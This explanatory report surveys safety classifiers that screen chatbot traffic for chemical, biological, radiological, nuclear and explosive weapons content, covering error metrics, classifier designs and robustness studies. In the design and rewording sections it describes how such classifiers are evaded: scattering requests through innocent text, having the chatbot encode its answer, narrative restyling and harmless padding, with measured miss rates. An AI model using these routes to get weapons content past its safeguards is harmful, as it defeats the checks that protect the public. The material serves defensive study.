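# How Robust Are LLM Safety Classifiers to Adversarial Inputs About Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear and Explosive Weapons?

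## What do safety classifiers decide, and why are weapons-related domains hard?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The text may be a user's prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's response, or the whole exchange. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use classifiers for many kinds of content, from self-harm to malware. Some of the most consequential classifiers screen for text that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapon. The more common abbreviation, CBRN, leaves out explosives.

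Language models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests. People bypass that training with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a safeguarded system produce content it should withhold. The classifier is a separate check that can still block the answer if a jailbreak works on the main model.

### Guards and graders

Classifiers do two different jobs. A guard runs during live use and can block an exchange. A grader is used in testing: after testers have tried to defeat a system hundreds or thousands of times, it marks the responses that contain harmful content. Many papers call a grader a judge. Testers use graders because large-scale red teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses) produces more text than they can afford to pay people to read.

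The same model can do both jobs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) lists offline benchmarking, automated red teaming and live guardrails as three uses of one kind of classifier, and examines four openly available examples. But errors have different consequences in each job.

When a guard misses harmful content, that content reaches the person who asked for it. When it flags harmless content, it denies someone such as a nurse or a chemistry student a legitimate answer. A grader that misses harmful content undercounts successful attacks, so a weak system looks safe and the developer may ship it. Eiras and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" for this reason. If the grader flags harmless content instead, a sound system looks weak and engineers spend time investigating failures that never happened.

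Users complain when a classifier wrongly blocks them, but misses easily go unnoticed. A person who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it, and a tester who trusts a classifier's grades has no reason to reread the answers it passed.

### Counting the errors

Take 100 invented items, 20 of them really harmful, and an imperfect classifier.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
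|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Really harmless | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The **false negative rate** is the share of harmful items labelled harmless (5 of 20, or 25%). **Recall** is the remaining share of harmful items, those the classifier caught (15 of 20, or 75%). The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items labelled harmful (4 of 80, or 5%). **Precision** is the share of items labelled harmful that are harmful (15 of 19, or about 79%). Precision depends on the proportion of harmful items as well as on the classifier, and it drops steeply when harmful items are rare, as they are in live traffic.

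Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the score counts as "harmful". Lowering the threshold catches more of the 20 harmful cases but also wrongly flags more of the 80 harmless ones. A false negative rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, since a classifier can get a false negative rate of zero by flagging everything.

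Published tests of safeguards mostly report an **attack success rate**, the share of test attempts that a grader counts as having obtained harmful content. Suppose the 100 items are responses to 100 jailbreak attempts and the classifier in the table is the grader. It reports a success rate of 19%. The true rate is 20%, so the grader looks excellent, yet nine of its labels are wrong and the two kinds of error have nearly cancelled out. If *s* is the true success rate, then

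reported rate = *s* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *s*) × false positive rate.

If the responses are written in a style that raises this grader's false negative rate to 75%, the reported rate falls to 9%, even though the system under test is just as weak as before.

Another measure of this kind of fragility is the **flip rate**, the share of correctly flagged items that the classifier labels harmless after a change that leaves the harm in place. If a tester rewords the 15 items the classifier caught and 6 of them now pass, the flip rate is 40%. If the five original misses stay missed, the false negative rate on the reworded set is 11 of 20, or 55%. The flip rate excludes those original misses, so it measures only the effect of the rewording.

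All of these numbers assume that somebody knows which 20 items are really harmful. For weapons-related content that is a large assumption.

### Why weapons content is hard to label

Weapons-related domains are hard largely because of dual use, where the same knowledge or work serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post from the company that develops Claude, gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, similarly says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the same information underlies a bioweapon and its antidote or vaccine. Topic words alone therefore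 can't separate legitimate uses from harmful ones. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Developers respond by writing down what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which uses a list of natural-language rules to define permitted and restricted categories. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals is permitted, while acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals is not. Such rules are based on what the person is trying to do, which is a better guide than subject matter, but they don't settle the wide range of cases in professional science where the activity itself is dual-use.

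Each company chooses how to treat that strip, and the choice affects what counts as an error. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic chose to block dual-use research and a safety margin of content that is very likely benign. It defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the intended scope, so blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question does not count as one if the question falls within that scope. Two developers could therefore publish identical false positive rates while blocking very different shares of biologists' legitimate questions.

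Responses about the same topic and activity can differ in how harmful they are. An encyclopedia-level account of how a class of weapon works is available in any library, but detailed, specific and *correct* instructions could help someone trying to build one. Sharma and colleagues make such instructions a condition of serious harm. They therefore scored their own tests by comparing how much detail an attacker extracted with how much the same model gives when unrestrained.

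A classifier can recognise technical-looking text fairly well, but it is less reliable at judging whether the text is correct. A confident, well-formatted answer with a fatal mistake is useless to an attacker, but a grader may mistake it for a correct one and record a successful attack. A terse or oddly presented answer may be correct and still pass as harmless. Graders mostly can't check answers against reality. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates models for AI companies, told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand pointed out in the same article that nobody can test the whole chain, because that would mean having someone build a bioweapon. The labels used to calculate every error rate are therefore expert opinion or another model's imitation of it.

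Weapons-related domains are also hard because building a weapon takes many steps, and a person can spread them over many questions, most of which are harmless on their own. A classifier that labels one exchange at a time may label every one correctly and still let the project through. Error rates measured on single exchanges don't capture this kind of failure. Catching it requires looking across a conversation or an account, and The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor account behaviour alongside their filters.

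### Why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks

No classifier catches everything, so developers have to decide which failures matter most. They usually choose universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues say such a strategy effectively turns the model into a version without safeguards.

This choice rests on an argument about uplift, the extra capability a person gets from the model beyond what they could manage without it. Sharma and colleagues worry most about non-experts becoming able to do expert-level work, and they argue that significant uplift of this sort has three requirements. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert usually can't tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one. The model must help with the vast majority of the distinct questions, since a complex process stalls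 at whichever step is missing. The help must also be detailed and specific. A universal jailbreak meets all three requirements, but a jailbreak that works on one question in five, or that yields vague or garbled answers, does not.

Later work offers some support for the reliability condition. According to Anthropic's (2026) system-card summaries, experts who red-teamed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, found that it made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. A novice with full access to the model would make the same mistakes.

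The argument also explains why an average error rate is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a guard misses 10% of harmful exchanges. If the misses fall at random, a person who needs ten separate answers has about one chance in ten billion of getting them all at the first attempt. Someone who keeps retrying should expect roughly 90 blocks, which account monitoring can detect. But if the misses all belong to one style of prompt, a person who knows that style gets ten answers and no blocks, even though the false negative rate is still 10%. That is a good reason to pay skilled people to search for such a strategy, as well as measuring averages over a test set.

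The criterion has a fairly big gap because it doesn't cover an expert who is stuck on a single step. This person needs only one good answer and can check answers and discard the bad ones, so none of the conditions for novice uplift apply. A safeguard could withstand every universal jailbreak tried against it and still give the expert that answer. The same applies to a well-funded team with several specialists who each need a little help.

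In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that the users included state-backed research groups. Leong's headline describes attempts to build weapons, while Anthropic referred only to work that *could* support their development. This is the same dual-use problem, but among users with real expertise. A month earlier, in its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had warned that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could speed up the offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes that several states probably maintain.

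### What developers now assume about their models

If models had nothing dangerous to teach, none of this would matter much. The largest developers no longer assume that.

OpenAI first applied its "High" designation in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The designation covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called the designation a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could provide such help.

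Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point at which a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised human expertise. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capability. It calls this treatment conservative and says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1. It judges that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 because the model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature by relying on abstracts.

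Anthropic bases each model's classifiers on these judgements. Its smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, have classifiers that restrict help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader ones that also restrict dual-use biology research, which partly covers the expert whom the universal-jailbreak criterion leaves out.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone because it has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is reserved for organisations that apply and are vetted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and that a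 less capable model answers those requests instead.

Anthropic again found that the CB-2 threshold had not been crossed. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have triggered the threshold. The system-card passages he quotes suggest movement toward it. Graders estimated that reproducing the test teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

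David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have reached no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Developers' own risk estimates depend on their safeguards. Anthropic rated the catastrophic chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as "low but not negligible" with mitigations in place, including real-time classifiers.

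## How is a classifier for weapons-related content built?

The best-documented design is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025. In this design, an input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the chatbot's response as it is generated. If either flags the text, the user gets no answer or only the beginning of one.

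Both classifiers are themselves language models. Anthropic's researchers began by giving a general-purpose model written instructions about what to look for. They then moved to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a single task. They switched partly because they could add new examples whenever red teamers found a weakness. A small fine-tuned model also costs less to run than a large general one. However, fine-tuning needs a very large number of labelled examples, and real conversations about making chemical weapons are scarce.

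### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic gets around the scarcity by having a language model write the examples. The process starts from a "constitution", the list of permitted and restricted categories that gives the method its name. For chemical weapons, the restricted list is fairly short and the permitted list is much longer. The permitted list covers ordinary chemistry, harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, and even harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams. This classifier is only supposed to catch chemical-weapons content, and without those harmful examples it might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

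A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to answer requests without refusing, writes prompts for every category, then writes harmful and harmless responses to each prompt. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled as harmful would train the classifier to flag refusals. The labels depend on the written categories, so a poorly defined category leads to mislabeled training data.

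The pipeline then augments the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. These changes leave the harm the same, which pushes the classifier to learn the content instead of the phrasing. Classifiers trained with more of these transformations generally caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. Anthropic also mixes in large pools of benign prompts and responses, which it collected from contractors, not from its customers' conversations.

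Adding training data didn't always help. The researchers also trained an early prototype on model-generated attacks and supposedly benign counterparts. They left this material out of their later chemical-weapons classifiers because the counterparts resembled the restricted categories so closely that they added noise to the training data.

When the researchers trained classifiers without the examples generated from the permitted list, keeping only the general benign pools, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. These harmless examples help because a classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives both high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, which lets more of the weapons chemistry through.

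Fine-tuning worked best on a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues suspect that a model already trained as an assistant has learned a broader idea of harm, which conflicts with the definition in the constitution. For example, it may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous even when the classifier's rules cover only chemical weapons.

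Finally, the researchers chose the two classifiers' thresholds together, trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Labelling a response before it is finished

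Chatbots stream their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the user reads along. A classifier that waited for the complete response would either delay every answer or flag harmful ones after the user had read them. The output classifier therefore has to score the response at every token, even though each training example has only one label for the whole response.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier to predict the label of the whole response from each prefix, meaning the text up to a given token. Let *y* be 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *pₖ* be the predicted probability of harm after *k* tokens. For a response of *n* tokens, training minimises

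loss = λ × *L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *pₖ*), summed over *k* = 1 to *n*.

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction. It equals −log *p* when the true label is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when it is 0, so it penalizes a confident mistake much more than an uncertain one. The next-token term is the ordinary language-modelling penalty. It keeps the model from losing its language ability while it learns to classify, and λ sets the term's weight.

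A 600-token response thus gives 600 predictions, all scored against the same label. If a certain kind of opening usually leads to restricted instructions, the classifier can reduce its loss by giving a high score during the opening, before the instructions appear. The method also takes little compute, because the classifier can store its calculations for earlier tokens and doesn't have to reread the response for each new token.

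One more adjustment reflects how the system uses the scores. Once it stops a response, it can't take the decision back, so what counts is the highest score so far. The researchers wanted to train on that running maximum, but then only the highest-scoring token affects the update, which can make training unstable. They blended the two versions:

*pₖ* = (1 − ω) × σ(*zₖ*) + ω × (highest σ(*zⱼ*) for any *j* up to *k*).

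Here *zₖ* is the logit, or raw score, at token *k*, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. The weight ω starts at 0, so every token contributes at first, and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

To test whether the classifier stops harmful responses soon enough, the researchers checked 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each response that the output classifier had blocked at the token where it fired, and asked a language model whether the visible part was already harmful. The model rated it harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of all attempts. This suggests that the classifier usually fires soon enough, but the result depends on an automated grader, and the reliability of such graders is in question.

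The two classifiers together added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Most of the text they processed was in the prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, compared with about 600 for responses.

### Reading the prompt and response together

A year later Anthropic published a successor. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tested the company's earlier design and found two types of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. The first type scattered a harmful request through innocent material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. The second had the chatbot disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without the prompt, which the output classifier never read.

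Disguises of this kind make the chatbot perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. Both drops are large, but Cunningham and colleagues were more worried about the gap between the two disguised scores, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that lowers performance even less.

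They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone. As the chatbot writes its response, the classifier scores it in small batches, together with the prompt. A coded answer that looks harmless by itself is easier to recognise alongside the instructions that set up the code. The researchers didn't need a new training method because they gave the existing input classifier the whole exchange.

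Red teamers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier about half as often per attempt as in the pair. But it used 50% more compute, because a fairly large model now checked the responses instead of a smaller one. Anthropic's remaining changes mostly aimed to reduce that compute by combining several filters.

### The arithmetic of combined filters

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, and their misses are independent. If the system blocks an exchange when *either* filter flags it, it misses only the harmful exchanges that both filters miss, which is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If the system blocks an exchange only when *both* filters flag it, it catches 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of harmful exchanges and misses 19%, nearly twice as many as one filter alone.

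Independence is a strong assumption because two filters trained on the same examples tend to fail on the same exchanges, and this overlap changes both results.

| Harmful exchanges that both filters miss | System misses if either flag blocks | System misses if only two flags block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 5% (half of each filter's misses) | 5% | 15% |
| 10% (the same misses exactly) | 10% | 10% |

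As the filters' misses overlap more, requiring only one flag becomes less of an advantage and requiring two becomes less harmful. When the filters miss exactly the same exchanges, the second filter adds nothing under either rule.

A developer uses past attacks to measure how often both filters miss the same attack. But someone searching for a jailbreak looks specifically for inputs that get past both, so the real miss rate can be higher than the calculated one.

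A cascade is a system in which a filter that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a second filter that uses more. In its simplest form, it blocks an exchange only when both filters flag it, so it misses any harmful exchange that either filter misses. Setting the first filter's threshold low reduces these misses. If the first filter then misses only 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10%, the cascade misses 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9%, when their errors are independent, which is close to the 10% it would miss if the second filter screened everything.

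A low threshold produces many false positives, but in a cascade these use extra computing time and don't block anyone. The more compute-intensive filter can clear a chemistry student's question before the student notices any check.

### Anthropic's cascade and its activation probe

Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade ran two exchange classifiers in sequence, the first using about a third as much compute as the second. They set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red teaming. At that threshold, it passed about 10% of traffic to the second classifier.

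The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which together cut the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of three. The two-stage arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The first-stage classifier now used 77% of the compute because it had to read everything. (If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first-stage classifier uses about 0.33 on all traffic, and the second-stage classifier adds an average of 0.1 because it reads only a tenth of it.) To save much more, the researchers needed a screen that used almost no compute.

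An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers the model calculates at each layer as it processes text. The model has to calculate these numbers anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. One pass through Gemma's much smaller 4B version takes about 8 billion.

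The probe itself is simple. If *aₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, then

*zₜ* = *W* · *aₜ* + *b*,

where *W* is a list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant. The sigmoid of *zₜ* gives the probability that the exchange is harmful.

Trained in the ordinary way, this probe did worse than it could have, and the researchers made two changes. They first smoothed the logits by averaging them over a window of *M* tokens:

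*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋ₘ₊₁*) / *M*.

The classifier smooths its logits over a window of *M* = 16 tokens. A single odd word can give one token a very high logit, which could stop a harmless answer without smoothing. In live use, the classifier replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing one number instead of sixteen.

The other change was to the loss, and it deals with an awkward consequence of predicting a whole-response label from each prefix. Imagine two responses with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. The ordinary loss pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, as a fair forecast of where the text might go. But the opening is harmless, and a guard shouldn't be half-inclined to block it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's penalty by how harmful the probe currently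 rates the text there:

loss = Σ *wₜ* × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄ₜ*)), with *wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ).

Both sums run over the token positions in the response. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

In a hypothetical response with three scored positions, smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3 would give weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

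If the response is harmful, the two low scores at the start are reasonable, because nothing harmful has appeared yet. An unweighted average would still give a loss of about 2.7, while the weighted loss is about 0.06. If the response is harmless, the final score of 3 is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer. The unweighted loss is then only about 1.0, while the weighted loss is about 3.0. Weighting therefore lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it penalises a confident false alarm almost in full wherever it occurs.

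On about 7,000 exchanges from past red teaming, each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. The probe beat the small classifier that had been the cascade's first stage and almost matched the larger one. Using activations from every layer also helped. However, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how the different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. Two external classifiers, which are separate models that take the text as input, ranked the attempts more similarly than the probe and an external classifier did. Averaging the probe with the larger external classifier caught clearly more attacks than either alone, while averaging two external classifiers helped only modestly. This fits the table above, where a second filter helps to the extent that it fails on different inputs. The probe learned from the same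 kind of examples as the external classifiers, so the difference presumably comes from what it takes as input.

In the final system the probe scores every exchange as the chatbot writes. When its score passes a threshold, an external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

This lets a high probe score outweigh a low score from the external classifier, which a rule requiring both to flag the exchange would not. Suppose the system blocks when the final logit is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the external classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the probe gives 4 instead, the result is 0.85 and the system blocks the answer. However, an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate gets no second check, so the threshold for escalation has to stay low. In a trial on real traffic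 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system refused about 1% of the escalated exchanges.

| Anthropic system | Computing cost of the safeguards (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe plus external classifier | 3.5 |

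The paper's headline figure, a roughly 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the single exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the original pair. Both figures cover only the safeguards. If the 23.7% overhead from 2025 applied to the original pair here, the final system would add a little under 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. This is a rough estimate because the two papers used somewhat different classifiers.

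Anthropic doesn't publish enough for anyone to rebuild the system. Sharma and colleagues publish their chemical-weapons rules but say they omit some details for security. Cunningham and colleagues don't publish the wider CBRN rules or the probe's threshold. Their system also guarded a model that is now several releases old.

### How other developers build theirs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the makers of open-weight guard models (which anyone can download and run) have made different trade-offs between cost and accuracy.

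| Design | What it reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Prompt and response separately | Before the response, then at each token |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The chatbot's activations, plus the text of escalated exchanges | Throughout the response |
| OpenAI's two-tier monitor | All content for its topic, then on-topic content for harm | The costlier check runs only on flagged topics |
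| Google DeepMind's probes | The chatbot's activations on the prompt | Before the response |
| OpenAI's open-weight guard | Text and a written policy | Whenever the deployer runs it |

OpenAI treats its gpt-5-thinking model as High capability in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that this designation activates its safeguards. The first tier is "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology, according to the card as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Related content then goes to a check that takes more compute. OpenAI had already put a reasoning monitor, a model that works through a case before giving a verdict, on o3 and o4-mini. CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that this monitor detects prompts about dangerous materials and instructs the chatbot to withhold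 the advice.

A topic filter is an extreme case of a generous first stage. It doesn't need to distinguish a vaccine question from a weapons question, because it sends both to the reasoning monitor, which uses more compute. A small model may do this well, since recognising biology is easier than recognising harm. The drawback is that every biology student's homework also goes to the reasoning monitor. And unlike Anthropic's probe, which looks for signs of harm directly, a topic filter misses harmful content that no longer resembles biology, so that content never reaches the reasoning monitor.

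OpenAI has also changed how the chatbot itself responds. Its "safe-completion" training rewards answers that stay within policy, such as a general explanation without actionable detail, instead of teaching the model only to comply or refuse. In principle, this leaves fewer dangerous responses for the monitor to catch. OpenAI mainly describes what its monitors do, and it appears not to have published training losses or a cost breakdown comparable to Anthropic's.

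**Google DeepMind.** *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to put activation probes into the public versions of Gemini. The main tests concern cyberattacks, not CBRN weapons, although the researchers expect many of the findings to carry over. The probes read activations from one middle layer while Gemini processes the prompt. They don't read the response, so they would have to detect a coded exchange from its setup alone.

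The hardest engineering problem was handling long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request might occupy fifty of them. A probe that averages over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from those few tokens, and in the tests this kind of probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt instead causes false positives, because every additional harmless token is another chance for a stray high score. One such probe missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

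Kramár and colleagues settled on something in between. Their selected probe slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest:

score = highest value, over all windows, of Σ *αⱼvⱼ* / Σ *αⱼ*.

Here *vⱼ* is the score for token *j*, and *αⱼ* is a learned weight for how much that token matters. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy overall but cost 22 times as much.

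Their cascade also differs from Anthropic's. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, flags it if the score is at or above τ₂, and sends it to a full language model only if the score falls in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting of the cascade still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of methods is less certain than the saving.

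In calculating error, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. Their selected probe had an error of 2.6% on this measure but missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns. A developer guarding against biological weapons might reasonably choose other weights, which could change which probe performs best. The paper doesn't give the thresholds Google uses in Gemini or describe what happens to a flagged prompt.

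Earlier open-weight guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, learn a set of harm categories in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also open-weight, instead reasons from a written policy that the deployer supplies. The deployer can change what the guard blocks by editing the policy, without generating new data or retraining the model, which makes it much quicker to adapt than a constitutional classifier.

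That approach is convenient but probably somewhat less accurate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that a dedicated classifier may perform better on more complex risks, and weapons-related content is surely one of them. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that giving a large model more worked examples in its instructions improved its performance, but never enough to match a smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task.

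A guard that reasons through every case is also slow. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose what to send to Safety Reasoner, its internal counterpart to gpt-oss-safeguard. It sometimes runs the assessment while the conversation continues, so a user may see part of an unsafe answer before the system intervenes.

With an open-weight guard, the deployer writes the weapons policy, picks the screening classifier and decides whether the user has to wait for the classifier's result. A published accuracy figure for the model therefore doesn't measure how well a particular company's guard works. Attackers can also test inputs on a private copy as often as they like, without the account monitoring that would detect repeated blocks on a hosted service.

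## How do rewording, encoding and surrounding context change the verdict?

A classifier learns from examples to recognise harmful text, so its verdict can depend on how the text is presented as well as on what it contains. Researchers measure this effect with flip rates or the change in error rates. They test four families of changes in presentation, each of which removes something the classifier relies on.

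| Family | What changes | What the classifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Phrasing, tone or format | The style it saw in training |
| Encoding and translation | The symbols or the language | Text it can read |
| Framing and padding | The harmless material around the harmful content | A clear signal |
| Spreading | Where the content sits in a document or conversation | A view of the whole |

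All four also appear in innocent prompts. People write in Swahili because they speak it, novelists put dangerous subjects into dialogue, and chemists paste long papers into chatbots. Developers therefore can't simply block prompts that take an unusual form.

### Rewording

Ordinary paraphrasing can change some verdicts. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model reword chatbot responses and discard any version whose meaning had changed. They ran the remaining versions through six open-weight guards. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the responses it had first confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it labelled safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses first confidently rated safe had a rewording labelled unsafe.

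These rates overstate the effect of a single rewording because they count a response as flipped if any of its rewordings changes the verdict. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 10% chance of flipping the verdict, 65% of responses would count as flipped. The rates are still the relevant measure for an attacker who can keep retrying. More seriously, Pinneri and Louizos used the guard's own score to label responses safe or unsafe, so some of the "unsafe" ones may have been harmless responses that the guard had wrongly flagged. In one of their examples, a guard gives a plain refusal an unsafe score. The responses also came from a dataset about toxic language, which has little in common with laboratory instructions.

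Pinneri and Louizos made the guards more consistent by training them to give every version of a response the same score. Let *pᵢ* be the guard's estimated probability that version *i* is safe, and let *p̂* be a shared target for all *n* versions. Training then minimises

loss = (1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|.

With the average score as the target, guards became consistent partly by rating everything as safer, and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a more cautious target, which uses the 25th percentile of the scores when a few versions look much safer than the rest, so those few can't raise the target. With this target, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard 3 model and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma model. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose slightly for both. Part of the gain carried over to styles that the guards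 hadn't trained on, although Llama Guard also flipped more safe responses to unsafe in those styles.

In March 2025, Eiras and colleagues tested four open classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as news and as a narrative. People then relabeled the rewritten text, which makes the results easier to interpret. Their labels agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time in every style, so the restyling had left the harm in place. In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues left the responses unchanged and put harmless text around them.

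| False negative rate | Original | Narrative style | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

The narrative style tripled the misses of the classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and responses. Its false positive rate also fell, from 22% to 14%, so some of the change was a general shift towards labelling content "harmless". A developer who knew which style to expect could correct that shift by lowering the threshold. The rest of the change was a reduced ability to tell harmful content from harmless, since overall accuracy fell from 83% to 75%.

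Llama Guard moved slightly in the opposite direction, missing one fewer harmful response and wrongly flagging three more harmless ones. Bulleted lists changed each classifier's misses by at most one response. With only 50 harmful responses, each miss adds two percentage points, so WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% means it went from one miss to six. The narrative result for HarmBench is large enough to take seriously, but the small differences in the table are not.

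### Framing and padding

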